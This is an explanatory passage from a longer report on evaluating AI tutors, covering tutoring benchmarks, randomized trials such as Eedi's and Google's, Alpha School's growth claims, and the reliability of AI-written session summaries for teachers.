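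They started with transcripts of human tutors teaching children in grades 2 to 7, mostly in math. Experienced teachers marked 1,536 moments when the tutor had an important choice to make, and explained what the student needed. Sometimes the student needed scaffolding, which is temporary support such as breaking a problem into smaller parts. At other times the student was ready for something harder, such as explaining why a correct answer works.

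To test an AI tutor, the researchers stop the transcript at one of these moments and have the tutor continue the session with a language model playing the student. The tutor gets three turns and the simulated student two. Another model then judges whether the tutor gave support when the teachers thought the student needed it, pushed when the student was ready, and avoided helping too much. A tutor that always helps does badly on the last two, and one that always withholds help does badly on the first.

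When the instructions just asked for good tutoring, the AI models often helped too much and rarely pushed students further. Their scores rose substantially when the instructions described the trade-off that the benchmark measures. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can improve a tutor just by changing its instructions. But a company can also raise its score by writing the benchmark's criteria into the instructions, and the models given such instructions relied on a fairly narrow set of teaching moves.

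TutorMoments measures how well a tutor's choices match the judgment of experienced teachers, which is a better proxy for learning than ratings or solved problems. But its students are simulated, so nobody learns anything during the test, and the researchers found that they learned unnaturally easily. StudentBench comes closer to measuring learning because it tests real students after a live session, without AI, though it needs new students for every new tutor.

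### What the first few hours can predict

The strongest argument for using the software's own data is that it can help predict later test results. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Role of Intelligent Tutors in K-12 Education* (2025) describes a study that used records from a reading game in Uganda and two math programs, iReady and MATHia, in U.S. middle schools. The researchers trained statistical models on data from students' first two to five hours with the software to predict their results on outside tests several months later. The models could predict fairly accurately which students would finish in the top or bottom fifth, but not their exact scores. Two of the most useful predictors were the share of problems a student got right and the average number of attempts per problem.

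A teacher could use this in October to find the students who are likely to struggle in May, without giving anyone an extra test. But the prediction doesn't show that the software taught them anything. The early records predicted about as well as a test that students took before they started using the software, and that test can't measure what the software taught. The records probably work mainly because students who already know more get more problems right in the first few hours and also do better in May.

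This is why a measure that predicts test results well can be a bad target. Suppose students who get 85% of their practice problems right usually finish near the top on the year-end test, and those who get 50% right usually finish near the bottom. A company that wants its students to look more successful can make the problems easier. The average success rate then rises from 65% to 85% and the model predicts much better results in May, but the students have learned no more than they would have otherwise. The company has mistaken a correlation for a cause, or wants its customers to make that mistake. The prediction was accurate only while the problems stayed as hard as they were when the researchers built the model.

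Predictions stay more accurate when teachers use them only to decide whom to help, as they might use an ungraded quiz. Even then, the help can make a prediction wrong, because it is meant to improve on the predicted result.

The number of skills mastered was also a good predictor in the first Tennessee trial. Among students with Khanmigo, each additional skill mastered per week was associated with a score 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. If a school required every student to master one more skill a week, students could do that by learning more, but also by picking easier skills, guessing until they got a lucky run or handing the work to an AI. The NUMI experiment comes close to testing such a policy. Its mastery rule pushed more students to reach three correct answers in a row, but their scores a week later were no better.

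## Does an outside standardized test settle the question?

An outside standardized test is better evidence of learning than anything a tutor's own software records, but it doesn't settle the question. It can miss what a few hours of tutoring taught, as happened when the British company Eedi and Google DeepMind tested an AI tutor. A company can also report the results of a good test in a misleading way, which is what critics accuse Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, of doing.

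### Why the vendor shouldn't write the test

A company that writes both the lessons and the test can easily make them alike without meaning to. Suppose its tutor always explains fractions with slices of pizza, and its test uses pizzas too. The tutored students have practiced the format of the test and the control group hasn't, so part of any gain comes from familiarity. A test written by someone else is less likely to favor either group.

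Two such tests are Star Maths, from the company Renaissance, and MAP Growth, from the American organization NWEA. Both are adaptive, meaning the software chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers. A ninth grader who works at a sixth-grade level soon gets sixth-grade questions. On an ordinary ninth-grade test, he might get nearly everything wrong in both September and June, even if he had learned a lot in between. Students also see different questions, so a teacher can't easily drill a class on a fixed list like the 20 tested skills in the earlier example.

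Researchers also try to name the main test before they see any results. Suppose a tutor has no effect, and the company measures ten unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a "significant" gain by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A company that reports only its best outcome could therefore make an ineffective tutor look effective.

### The 2025 pilot

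Hundreds of British secondary schools use Eedi's math software in lessons. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and each wrong answer points to a particular misconception. For example, a student who answers 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 has probably added the tops and the bottoms separately. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the software either showed a pre-written hint or opened a text chat with a tutor.

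In some chats the tutor was a human expert. In others it was LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and a human tutor checked every message before sending it. The tutors sent 74% of LearnLM's messages unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest, so the trial tested an AI and a person working together.

| Share of students who answered correctly | Hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
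| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The top row shows little about learning, because the students had just discussed that question. The bottom row is more informative, because the next unit covered a new topic that built on the last one. Tutoring's advantage over hints shrank from more than 25 percentage points on the same question to 4.5 points (human tutors) or 10 points (supervised AI) on the new topic.

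Supervised AI did an estimated 5.5 points better than human tutors on the new topic. Eedi announced that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support, and the researchers put the probability of this at 93.6%. But their 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so human tutors may have been just as good. The trial also couldn't compare the two over a longer period, because the software chose between them for each chat and the same student could get both.

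### The 2026 trial

For the second trial, each student stayed in one group throughout. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports the results for 1,179 students in 10 UK schools. They spent one class period a week, about 30 to 35 minutes, practicing math on Eedi for 10 weeks. After a wrong answer, they got one of four kinds of help:

- the software's standard help, without a tutor
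- a chat with a human tutor
- a chat with an AI tutor whose messages a human approved
- the same AI tutor, with a summary of the student's past misconceptions and work habits

Eedi's *Launched* explains that the AI tutor starts only after a student answers a question wrong and stays on that question's topic. The company presents this as a response to the Turkish trial, in which students with plain GPT-4 did worse on the exam.

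A few days before the tutoring began, the researchers publicly registered Star Maths as their main outcome (Brazão, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, 2026), so Eedi couldn't choose the measure after seeing the results.

Students who got any kind of tutoring answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% after the standard help. But the gain didn't carry over to Star Maths. Among the 916 students who took the test before and after, those with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with the standard help, and those with human tutors scored slightly lower. Giving the AI the extra information about each student made little difference. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told The 74 that the AI probably didn't need it, because it already had information on the misconception behind each wrong answer.

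Chatting with a tutor after each mistake didn't noticeably raise scores on a broad test compared with getting the standard help. All four groups practiced on Eedi, so the trial doesn't show whether Eedi is better than ordinary lessons.

The 74 contrasts the tie between AI and human tutors in the larger trial with the AI's lead in the pilot, but the two results come from different kinds of questions. The pilot's 66.2% was for the first question on a new topic, while the larger trial's 56% to 58% was for a question like the one the student had just missed. The pilot's interval also included no difference, so a tie in a larger trial isn't very surprising.

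Groot finds the tie promising because most schools can't afford human tutors. That would be a good argument if human tutoring had worked, but on Star Maths, students with human tutors did no better than students with the standard help, which needs no tutor.

### Why Star Maths scores didn't move

The gains may have been real but short-lived. The follow-up question came right after the help, so the chat may have raised retrieval strength without adding much storage strength, in the terms of the memory theory described earlier. Students would then have lost most of the gain before they took Star Maths.

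The gains may also have lasted but covered too few topics to noticeably raise the test score. Suppose an outside test draws evenly on 60 topics and the tutor helped a student with six of them. If tutoring permanently raised her chance of a right answer on those six by 14 percentage points, her expected score would rise by 14 × 6/60, or 1.4 points out of 100. A broad test still makes sense, because the school presumably wants students to get better at math as a whole. If it only wanted to fix six misconceptions, a quiz on those six topics would have been a better test.

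Another possibility is that the students had too little tutoring. Ten weekly sessions total five to six hours, and students saw a tutor only after a mistake. In the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy, students gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. At that rate, six hours would add about 0.04 SD. That figure compares practice with other lessons, whereas every group in Eedi's trial practiced.

The trial might have missed a small benefit from tutoring. According to its registration, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI groups was 58.6%, with 375 students in each. The plan included only 225 students in the standard help group, and 263 students in the trial didn't take both tests. On the same assumptions, the chance of detecting a 0.1 SD advantage for one of the AI tutors over the standard help was only around 40%. The flat result makes a gain of 0.2 SD unlikely,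 but 0.1 SD is still possible. Eedi describes 0.10 SD as typical for education trials, and it found that the benefits of its platform without the AI tutor built up over two years.

The researchers attribute the slightly lower scores with human tutors to tutored students covering less material in more depth. This could cancel out the benefit of better help. Suppose, for example, that each question takes a minute, students get half of them wrong, the standard help takes one minute and a chat takes four.

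| In a 30-minute session | Standard help | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 20 | 10 |
| Mistakes | 10 | 5 |
| Share who get a similar question right afterwards | 43% | 57% |
| Mistakes put right | 4.3 | 2.9 |

The tutor deals with each mistake better but deals with fewer of them. A company that reports only the 57% and the 43% leaves out the extra time the tutor takes. But a mistake that a student has talked through may stay fixed for longer, in which case the tutor could still have better results by the end of the year.

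Star Maths may still be able to detect gains from tutoring. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) used it as the main outcome in a trial of Maths-Whizz, a program that adapts to each child, with 10,369 pupils in 63 English primary schools. The Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that commissioned the trial, reports that pupils assigned to the program gained about one extra month's progress from an average of 32 minutes a week, about the same weekly time as in Eedi's trial. But the children were 6 to 10 years old, and they used Maths-Whizz on top of their usual math lessons, so they probably also did more math.

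MAP can also detect the effects of tutoring. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* reports 61% more growth on MAP after a school program for 635 students in grades 5 to 8 added human tutors to an AI tutor. The study compared fall and spring without random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the trials.

To tell whether gains faded or were narrow, researchers need a test that covers only the topics students practiced but comes weeks later. Brazão's registration included something like this, with up to two eight-question quizzes on topics from the previous four weeks. If tutored students do better on such quizzes but not on Star Maths, their gains lasted but were narrow. If they do no better on either, the gains probably faded, or students lost as much by covering less material as they gained from the help.

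Eedi has released its data, including the results it didn't expect, which many companies wouldn't have done. According to The 74, Eedi began another trial in September with more than 15,000 students, in which the AI talks to students directly and humans step in only if a conversation goes wrong. *Bridging the Gap*, a project description from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, outlines a trial that will compare Eedi's platform in class with schools' usual practice. That comparison is closer to what a school needs to know before buying the platform.

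### Did tutoring help girls and hurt boys?

The flat average could hide opposite effects for girls and boys. Tutored girls tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls with the standard help, while tutored boys did worse, especially those with human tutors. The researchers suggest that some boys may see a compulsory chat after every mistake as a "signal of failure."

They call these findings tentative, which is reasonable. If the 916 students were half boys and divided among the groups as planned, about 86 boys had the standard help and about 86 had a human tutor. With groups this small, a difference of 0.1 SD can easily be chance, and it would need to be nearly 0.2 SD to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The public registration also doesn't list a comparison between girls and boys, and researchers who look at enough subgroups after finding no clear overall effect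 will usually find one that stands out.

The result is still worth checking in a larger trial because, if it holds up, schools might let students choose whether to open a chat after a mistake.

### How Alpha School gets to "2x"

In Eedi's trial, nobody had much reason to push up the Star Maths score, so it worked like an audit test. Alpha School also uses a good outside test, but it advertises the results and gives students prizes for them. Scientific American reports that most of its campuses charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year. Students do two hours of academic work a day on a platform called TimeBack, which the company markets as an AI tutor, and spend the rest of the day in workshops. Alpha employs "guides" instead of teachers, and they motivate students but don't plan lessons. Alpha says its students learn twice as much as their peers.

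The evidence for this comes from MAP Growth, a test that millions of American students take several times a year. MAP scores every grade on the same scale. According to Alpha's website, an average third grader scores about 188 in math in the fall, and an average eleventh grader about 226. NWEA publishes how much students in a given grade with a given starting score typically gain, and about half of students nationally reach that projected gain. For comparison, The 74's *Microschool students keep pace academically on national test, new data shows* (2026) reports that 47% of students in very small private schools beat their expected growth in math, and just over half did in reading.

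The journalist Kelsey Piper explains in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers* (2026) that Alpha calculates "2x" by dividing a student's actual growth by the projected growth. A third grader with average reading scores might be expected to gain 7 points from fall to winter, so a gain of 14 points counts as 2x growth.

Piper mainly objects that this number becomes meaningless when the projection is close to zero, as it often is in high school. A ninth grader who reads at the 90th percentile is expected to gain only 0.23 points from fall to spring. If she gains 2 points, which is within normal random variation, her growth is 2 / 0.23, or about 9x, even though she hasn't learned nine times as much as anyone else.

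Her arithmetic is right. The next question is how hard it is to reach 2x in an ordinary school. Suppose students' gains follow a bell curve around the projection, with a standard deviation of 7 points.

| | Third grader | Ninth grader |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 7 points | 0.23 points |
| Gain that counts as 2x | 14 points | 0.46 points |
| Chance of reaching 2x with ordinary teaching | 16% | 49% |

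The 7-point spread is hypothetical, but with any realistic spread, the same label would be unusual for the third grader and about as likely as not for the ninth grader.

Averaging makes this worse. Piper cites a parent at Alpha, Peter Naimoli, who alleges that the school gets figures such as "2.6x" by averaging the multiples of all its students. If one student grows exactly as expected and another is the ninth grader with 9x, the average is 5x. But if the first student was expected to gain 7 points and did, the two together gained 9 points where 7.23 were expected, which is 1.2x. Adding up the points before dividing would solve most of the problem, because students with tiny projections would no longer dominate the result.

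Alpha School's own figures have the same weakness. *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here’s What the Data Actually Says* gives its largest multiple, 5x, for eleventh-grade math, where students gained 10 points and the national norm was 2. In eleventh-grade reading, the norm was zero or negative, so no sensible multiple can be calculated.

Piper also argues that high scores aren't surprising when the school offers huge prizes for them. Prizes explain high scores better than they explain growth because, as with NAEP, effort distorts growth only if it changes between tests. A prize for growth gives students a reason to do badly on the fall test, though there is no evidence that Alpha's students do this.

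Her criticism of tiny samples is better supported, but only for some of Alpha's claims. The growth figure for its gifted program came from five children, according to a 2025 review she cites. Alpha's published winter 2025–26 results cover about 407 measurements of growth in math, including 42 kindergartners and 50 second graders.

### What is left of Alpha's claim

Alpha's conditional growth percentiles are a better measure than its multiples. They compare a student's growth with that of students in the same grade who started with the same score, so they aren't inflated when expected growth is small. Alpha reports percentiles from the 83rd to the 99th, depending on the grade. It argues that this answers the objection that its students started ahead, because the comparison accounts for starting scores.

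These percentiles suggest that Alpha's students gain more than similar students elsewhere, but how large the advantage looks depends on whether schools or students are being compared. In fourth-grade math, Alpha's weakest result, the school's growth was at the 83rd percentile among schools, while its median student's growth was at the 65th among students. Both can be correct because school averages vary much less than individual students' results, so a school whose typical student is moderately above average can rank near the top. The median student's percentile is more useful to a parent who wants to know how a child is likely to do.

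The analysis also calls for some caution. Alpha's principal gave the data to two chatbots, Gemini and Claude, and the company published their replies, with headings such as "Beyond 'Top 1%'" and "The Apex of the Apex." One reply compares SAT scores projected from Alpha's MAP results with the averages that students at elite private schools actually earned on the SAT.

Journalists have since seen figures that Alpha didn't publish. Only 42% of students met the 2x goal in both math and reading, according to *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026), a Fortune article that draws on data first reported by The New York Times. About half of the K-8 students at the private campuses missed the goal in math, and about one in five missed it in reading. Among students who started in the lower half nationally in math, 37% met the math goal by winter.

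Most students therefore didn't get what the advertising promised. But Alpha's goal is much harder than NWEA's projection, which only half of students reach. In the invented third-grade example, only 16% of students would reach 2x with ordinary teaching. If half of Alpha's K-8 students really doubled their expected growth in math, the school did very well by national standards. Piper similarly guesses that the gains are real for children who suit the program, but far smaller than the advertised multiples.

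Even if the gains are real, they could come from the students rather than the school, as with the keen students who used Goblins. Alpha's fees exclude most families. Meyer, in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, notes that Alpha also turns away applicants whom another school has suspended or expelled, and looks for children who are "coachable." These children's scores might grow faster at any school than those of other children who started with the same score.

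The best evidence would come from students Alpha didn't choose. The Texas Tribune (2026) and ProPublica looked at results for lower-income students and at charter schools (public schools run by independent organizations) that worked with the company, and consulted five education experts. The experts said that in these cases, either Alpha hadn't released enough data to check its claims or state test scores fell far short of the growth it had claimed. They added that private schools don't have to publish their data, so they can pick the best examples. No independent study has compared Alpha's students with similar children who didn't attend.

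More than 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina now use the software, which makes such a study possible. Arshad points out that public schools will be a harder test because they can't remove struggling students and don't offer Alpha's prizes. A district with more interested schools than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare the state test scores of the schools that were chosen with those of the schools that weren't.

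Even a fair study of Alpha as a whole wouldn't show whether its AI tutor works. Five Twelve Thirteen's *Alpha School's Secret Sauce*, an essay by a critic, credits the results to a school built around motivating children to work hard with mediocre software. Piper, who tried the apps herself, also doubts that they explain the results. Parents and guides told Wired that some students worked late into the night to meet their goals, so the "two hours" may be an undercount, and some of the growth may come from longer hours rather than faster learning.

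### A gain of 0.26 SD in Sierra Leone

Google got a much better result from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools. The students used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, for eight weeks in sessions led by their teachers. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports a math gain of 0.26 standard deviations, which Google equates to more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained the most.

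The test measured progress in math over those eight weeks, not whether students still knew the material months later. The 0.26 SD gain on it can't be compared directly with the flat Star Maths scores in Britain. Tests usually show larger effects the closer they are to what students have just practiced. The trials also made different comparisons. Google tested what Guided Learning adds to students' progress in math, while Eedi compared a tutor with other help inside the same software. A tutor could easily improve students' progress and still be no better than the other help.

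The "year of progress" also needs careful interpretation. Eedi reports that its platform without the AI tutor raised scores in England by 0.30 SD in two years, which it calls about four months of extra progress, using the Education Endowment Foundation's conversion. In Sierra Leone, a slightly smaller effect of 0.26 SD equals more than a year. Both figures can be right, because students in Sierra Leone typically gain much less in a year. If students at an English school gained 0.26 SD from the tutor, that would equal three or four months of progress at best.

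## What can an AI-written session summary tell a teacher?

A session summary can show a teacher what a student worked on, what she asked and where she got stuck. It is much weaker evidence of what she understands, because it describes work she did with help. It can still be useful for planning tomorrow's lesson, since a tutoring chat may show exactly which step confused a student. An outside test such as Star Maths is little help with that because students take it only a few times a year.

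Most teachers can't read all their students' chats with an AI tutor. Suppose a teacher has 120 students who each have two chats a week. At three minutes a chat, reading them all would take 12 hours a week. Summaries that take 20 seconds each to read would cut that to 80 minutes. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) analyzes real chats, in which 203 people had 2,214 conversations containing 16,851 exchanges with the AI.

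### From the chat to the summary

The software starts with a log of the chat, which contains only what the student typed and what the tutor replied. The log leaves out her scratch paper, a hint from a friend and anything she asked another chatbot. Some systems also remove sensitive details at this stage, including the one in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

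The software then gives the log to a language model with a prompt, the written instructions for the task. If the prompt is only a request for a summary, the model has to decide what matters. A rubric limits that choice by listing what to look for and how to judge it. *SafeTutors* (2026), a set of tests for AI tutors, has a rubric for deciding whether a tutor gave away the answer. The model must quote the tutor's words and compare them with a worked solution before deciding, so a person can check the decision against the quotation.

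The rules can change the result a great deal, especially the rule for deciding when a student understands. In the study of 203 users, a student could show understanding by applying an idea correctly or just by writing "I see" or "that makes sense." *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) scored the same 2,250 tutoring conversations in several ways. By the strictest rule, which looked for the exact answer to a new problem, tutoring succeeded 42.1% of the time. When an AI judge also accepted paraphrases and evidence of reasoning, the figure was 81.3%. Human raters mostly agreed with the AI judge, so the strict rule was probably too harsh. The students were language models, so neither figure measures real learning. Still, a teacher who reads that a student "understands" should want to know which kind of rule the software used.

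Ma and colleagues built a system for programming courses in which a model summarizes a single student's session. It sorts the student's messages by whether they concern planning a solution, monitoring progress (such as finding bugs) or improving code. The instructor gets the number of messages in each category, a short account of the session and warnings, for instance that the student relied too much on direct answers.

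Finally, the software can combine many students' chats into a class digest, such as a list of the most common questions. If 11 of 28 students asked why a minus sign turned into a plus, the teacher can go over it with everyone.

### The Colleague AI pilot

Twenty-one teachers in Washington State spent seven weeks in spring 2025 trying out Colleague AI, a classroom platform that writes summaries of this kind. More than 600 students in grades 6 to 12 used it. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teachers rated more than 140 summaries on five qualities. The company's *Research & Development Update* defines each quality.

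| Quality | What teachers judged | Summaries rated "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Is it easy to understand? | 90% |
| Accuracy | Do the facts match the chat? | About two-thirds |
| Relevance | Does it pick out what mattered most? | About two-thirds |
| Completeness | Is anything relevant missing? | About two-thirds |
| Usefulness | Does it help a teacher? | About two-thirds |

A "yes" meant the summary needed no changes, "partially" meant it had minor issues, and "no" meant it had several problems. Half of the summaries got "yes" on all five qualities, and only four got "no" on more than one.

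These are decent results for a new feature, but the gap between clarity and accuracy is a problem. A teacher can see at a glance whether a summary is clear, but to check its accuracy she has to read the chat, which is the work the summary was meant to save her. In a class of 30, about ten summaries would have at least a minor inaccuracy, and most of those would probably be as easy to read as the others.

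The faults seem to have clustered in certain summaries. If the five ratings had been unrelated, only about 18% of the summaries would have got "yes" on all of them (0.9 × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔), but half did. The teachers' comments suggest that the AI did badly with very short messages, messages unrelated to learning and students who were frustrated with the AI itself. Teachers also found it unclear how the AI assessed a student's engagement.

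K-12 Dive reports that Khan Academy found many chats in which students just typed "idk," as some did in the Tennessee trial. A student who types "idk" three times could be lost, bored or hoping to be given the answer. A good summary would include a note that the chat contains too little to tell which.

The platform also wrote a report on each student, based on everything the student did there. Some curious students used their chats mainly to test what the AI could do, and their reports tended to describe them as less engaged and in need of academic support. Their own teacher would probably recognize the mistake, but a new teacher or a counselor might not.

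In 64% of ratings of these student reports, the teacher said the report mostly or completely matched what she already knew about the student. This is reassuring, but a report that matches what the teacher already knows doesn't add much, and when the report and the teacher disagreed, nobody checked which was right. The lists of common questions, which need the least interpretation by the AI, were rated most helpful.

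The pilot measured the opinions of teachers who had volunteered, been paid and helped design the product. Four of the nine authors worked for Colleague AI. The ratings don't show whether students learn more when their teachers have AI-written session summaries.

### Why did the student get it wrong?

A teacher planning a lesson wants to know why students made their mistakes. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of AI tutoring. In 20 of them, the AI explicitly estimated what the student knew or was thinking. Only nine of those 20 also used the estimate to choose what help to give, followed a stated teaching approach and measured a result afterwards.

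In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can explain students' mistakes. They picked 100 mistakes from transcripts of Third Space Learning, a company whose human tutors teach math online, and favored types that are hard to tell apart. Two researchers sorted the mistakes by cause. A student might have chosen the wrong operation, slipped while using the right method or had a wrong idea, such as that 0 × n = n. The researchers could also decide that the transcript didn't contain enough evidence to tell. Three AI models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then did the same sorting.

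Cohen's kappa measures agreement. It is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The AI models had a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78 with each other, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the researchers' final labels. A school therefore can't check one AI's diagnosis by asking another AI. The task was also hard for people. The two researchers disagreed on 29 of the 100 moments before discussing their differences, for a kappa of 0.59.

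But when the AI models erred, they mostly diagnosed a conceptual gap, meaning a wrong idea about the math. When the researchers found too little evidence for any diagnosis, the models still reported a conceptual gap 35% of the time. In one case, a student got two steps of a division right before the recording became unclear, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

Errors like these add up in a class digest. If 20 students' chats were too unclear to diagnose, the digest would report about seven conceptual gaps without good evidence for them. The teacher might then spend a lesson on ideas her students already understand. One tutor whom Cohn and colleagues interviewed also worried that students might start to think they are bad at math because of a few slips.

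### A six-line algebra chat

Suppose a student is solving 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1, which requires distribution, or multiplying −2 by both x and −3. In line 1 of her six-line chat with the tutor, she asks for help and shows her first step, 5 − 2x − 6 = 1, where the 6 should be positive. The tutor suggests in line 2 that she look again at the last sign, and in line 3 she types "idk." In line 4, the tutor explains that −2 times −3 is +6 and writes out the corrected equation, 5 − 2x + 6 = 1. In line 5, she replies "oh i see," simplifies the equation to 11 − 2x = 1 and gets x = 5. In line 6, the tutor congratulates her on using distribution correctly.

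An AI might write, "The student corrected a sign error, solved the equation and now understands distribution." But the tutor corrected the sign error, and the student never distributed the −2 correctly. The "oh i see," the right final answer and the tutor's praise could easily have misled the AI. The summary would even be correct under the rule that counts "I see" as a sign of understanding.

A better summary needs to distinguish hints from steps that the tutor supplied. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how fairly AI tutors treat different students, has a usable rule for this. A tutor has given away part of the answer if it states a key intermediate result that the student was supposed to find. A question or a hint about where to look doesn't count. By this rule, line 2 is a hint, and line 4 gives the step away.

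| What happened | Lines | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied −2 by x correctly, but got the sign of the 6 wrong | 1 | None |
| Didn't find the mistake after a hint | 2–3 | Hint |
| Got the right sign and the corrected equation from the tutor | 4 | Tutor supplied the step |
| Combined 5 and 6, then solved 11 − 2x = 1 | 5 | None |
| Not shown: why she made the mistake, and whether she can distribute a negative number alone | | |

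This table is about as long as the chat, so it would save time only with longer chats. The teacher could get a shorter version: "Solved 11 − 2x = 1 without help. Needed the tutor to distribute −2 (line 4)." This is still much more useful than "understands distribution" because it shows the teacher what to check. She could ask the student to solve 7 − 3(x − 2) = 4 on paper. If the student gets x = 3, they can probably distribute a negative number. If they get x = −1, they have made the same mistake.

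The last row is in the table because the cause is unknown. The student may think that the minus sign applies only to the first term, or she may just have been careless. Given what Cohn and colleagues found, an AI would probably assume the first.

### Hiding the chat, or showing the evidence

The line numbers help only if the teacher can open the chat, but students who know that a teacher can read everything may feel watched and stop asking honest questions. Ma and colleagues therefore designed their dashboard to show instructors the summary, the counts and the warnings by default, but not the messages.

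To test a prototype, the researchers loaded it with 230 chat sessions from 22 students in a 2024 programming course and replaced the students' names. Six instructors and eight students explored it for about half an hour. On a five-point scale, the instructors gave it an average of 4.67 for saving work, 4.5 for usefulness and 4.0 for trustworthiness. The trust rating doesn't mean much, because the instructors couldn't see the chats to check for mistakes. One instructor asked for an option to inspect the details for students at risk, and another suggested letting students choose how much to share.

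The eight students were generally comfortable with instructors seeing an overall summary or the concepts they had asked about. One didn't want instructors to know how many questions they had asked, and another wanted their wrong guesses kept private. Wanting to hide wrong guesses is understandable, but the one in line 1 of the algebra chat is the most useful thing the teacher could see. Another student warned that students would be less willing to use the AI tools if summaries were used as evidence of plagiarism and affected grades.

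Privacy is less of an obstacle when the AI summarizes work that students wrote for their teacher anyway. *LearnLens* (Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did this with short written answers from a middle school course on rainfall and runoff. Its dashboard showed students' answers next to an AI-written account of what the class understood and where it was confused. With a simple prompt, the AI sometimes invented problems. It confused the course's topic with the wider water cycle and advised teachers to emphasize the latter, which wasn't in the curriculum. The researchers then added the course's goals and examples of correct answers to the prompt.

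Two sixth-grade teachers were shown the dashboard in a one-hour interview. They valued seeing exactly what students had written. They trusted the AI's descriptions of the answers but were wary of its teaching advice, because that couldn't come from the data. This distinction seems sensible, because the AI has processed every answer, which the teacher may not have time to read, but it has much less information about her class than she does.

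Teachers in other small studies also wanted to check the AI's claims. Davalos, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction*, built a dashboard that tracks students' eyes as they read, with AI-written reports and a chatbot that answers questions about the data. Both teachers who tested the chatbot found it helpful, but they worried about claims they couldn't check against the raw data and asked for a way to do so. In a master's thesis, *Design and Study of Evidence-Linked AI Support for Reviewing Multi-Source Student Synthesis* (Tahir, 2026), three participants reviewed students' essays with AI comments, and all three checked the comments against the students' own words before accepting them.

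Software can do some of this checking. Tahir's system compared the passages that the AI cited with the original texts. A similar check could confirm that a quotation in a session summary appears in the chat, but not that the AI interpreted it correctly. A school could also keep most of the conversation private by showing teachers only the summary by default and letting them open just the lines it cites.

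All of these studies are very small, and they record what people thought of the tools. They can show that teachers want to see the evidence, but not that seeing it improves their decisions.

### The student's own summary

A teacher can also ask the student to write the summary. This gives the teacher a different kind of evidence, because the student has to decide what mattered and put it into her own words. Writing the summary may also help her learn. According to a theory by Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie, which Cohn and colleagues use as background, students learn more when they produce something of their own than when they only take information in.

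Good evidence supports self-explanation, in which students explain to themselves why something is true or how a step works. In a 1994 experiment by Chi and colleagues, eighth graders who explained each sentence of a text about the circulatory system learned more than students who read the text twice. The evidence for summarizing is weaker. In 2013 John Dunlosky and colleagues reviewed ten common study techniques and rated the usefulness of self-explanation as moderate and that of summarizing as low, partly because many students need training to summarize well.

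Timing also affects what a summary can show. In a 2003 experiment by Keith Thiede and Mary Anderson, students who summarized texts after a delay judged their understanding more accurately than those who summarized them right away. This fits the theory of memory described earlier, so a teacher would probably learn more from a summary the student writes the day after the chat.

For the algebra chat, "I learned how to distribute" would show almost nothing. "−2 times −3 is +6" would be better, but the student could have copied it from line 4. The teacher would learn more by asking her to explain why the 6 is positive and to make up another equation where the same thing happens. A student who hasn't understood the step will find that hard without help.

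A chatbot can write all of this in seconds, including a convincing mistake and a sentence about how the student overcame it. A summary that a student hands in from home therefore has the same weakness as her homework. Tahir similarly argues that the finished text of an essay based on several sources doesn't show which sources the student used or how systematically she read them. A summary that the student writes in class, without devices, is much better evidence.

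Comparing the two summaries may be more useful than reading either one alone. If the AI reports that the student understands distribution but she writes that she still doesn't know where the plus sign came from, the teacher should believe the student.

### How people could game a summary

A session summary, like an ungraded quiz, is fairly safe to use until it affects grades. In July 2025 Instructure, which makes the learning platform Canvas, announced a partnership with OpenAI in which students would chat with AI inside Canvas and "key learning evidence" from the chats would go to the teacher's gradebook. This may be convenient for teachers, but it would give students a reason to produce chats that look like learning.

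Students could easily game a session summary. They could type "that makes sense" after every hint, work out the answers with another chatbot and then have a flawless conversation with the official tutor, or have an AI agent hold the whole conversation. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) warns that people can game any automated measure, including an AI that judges what students write.

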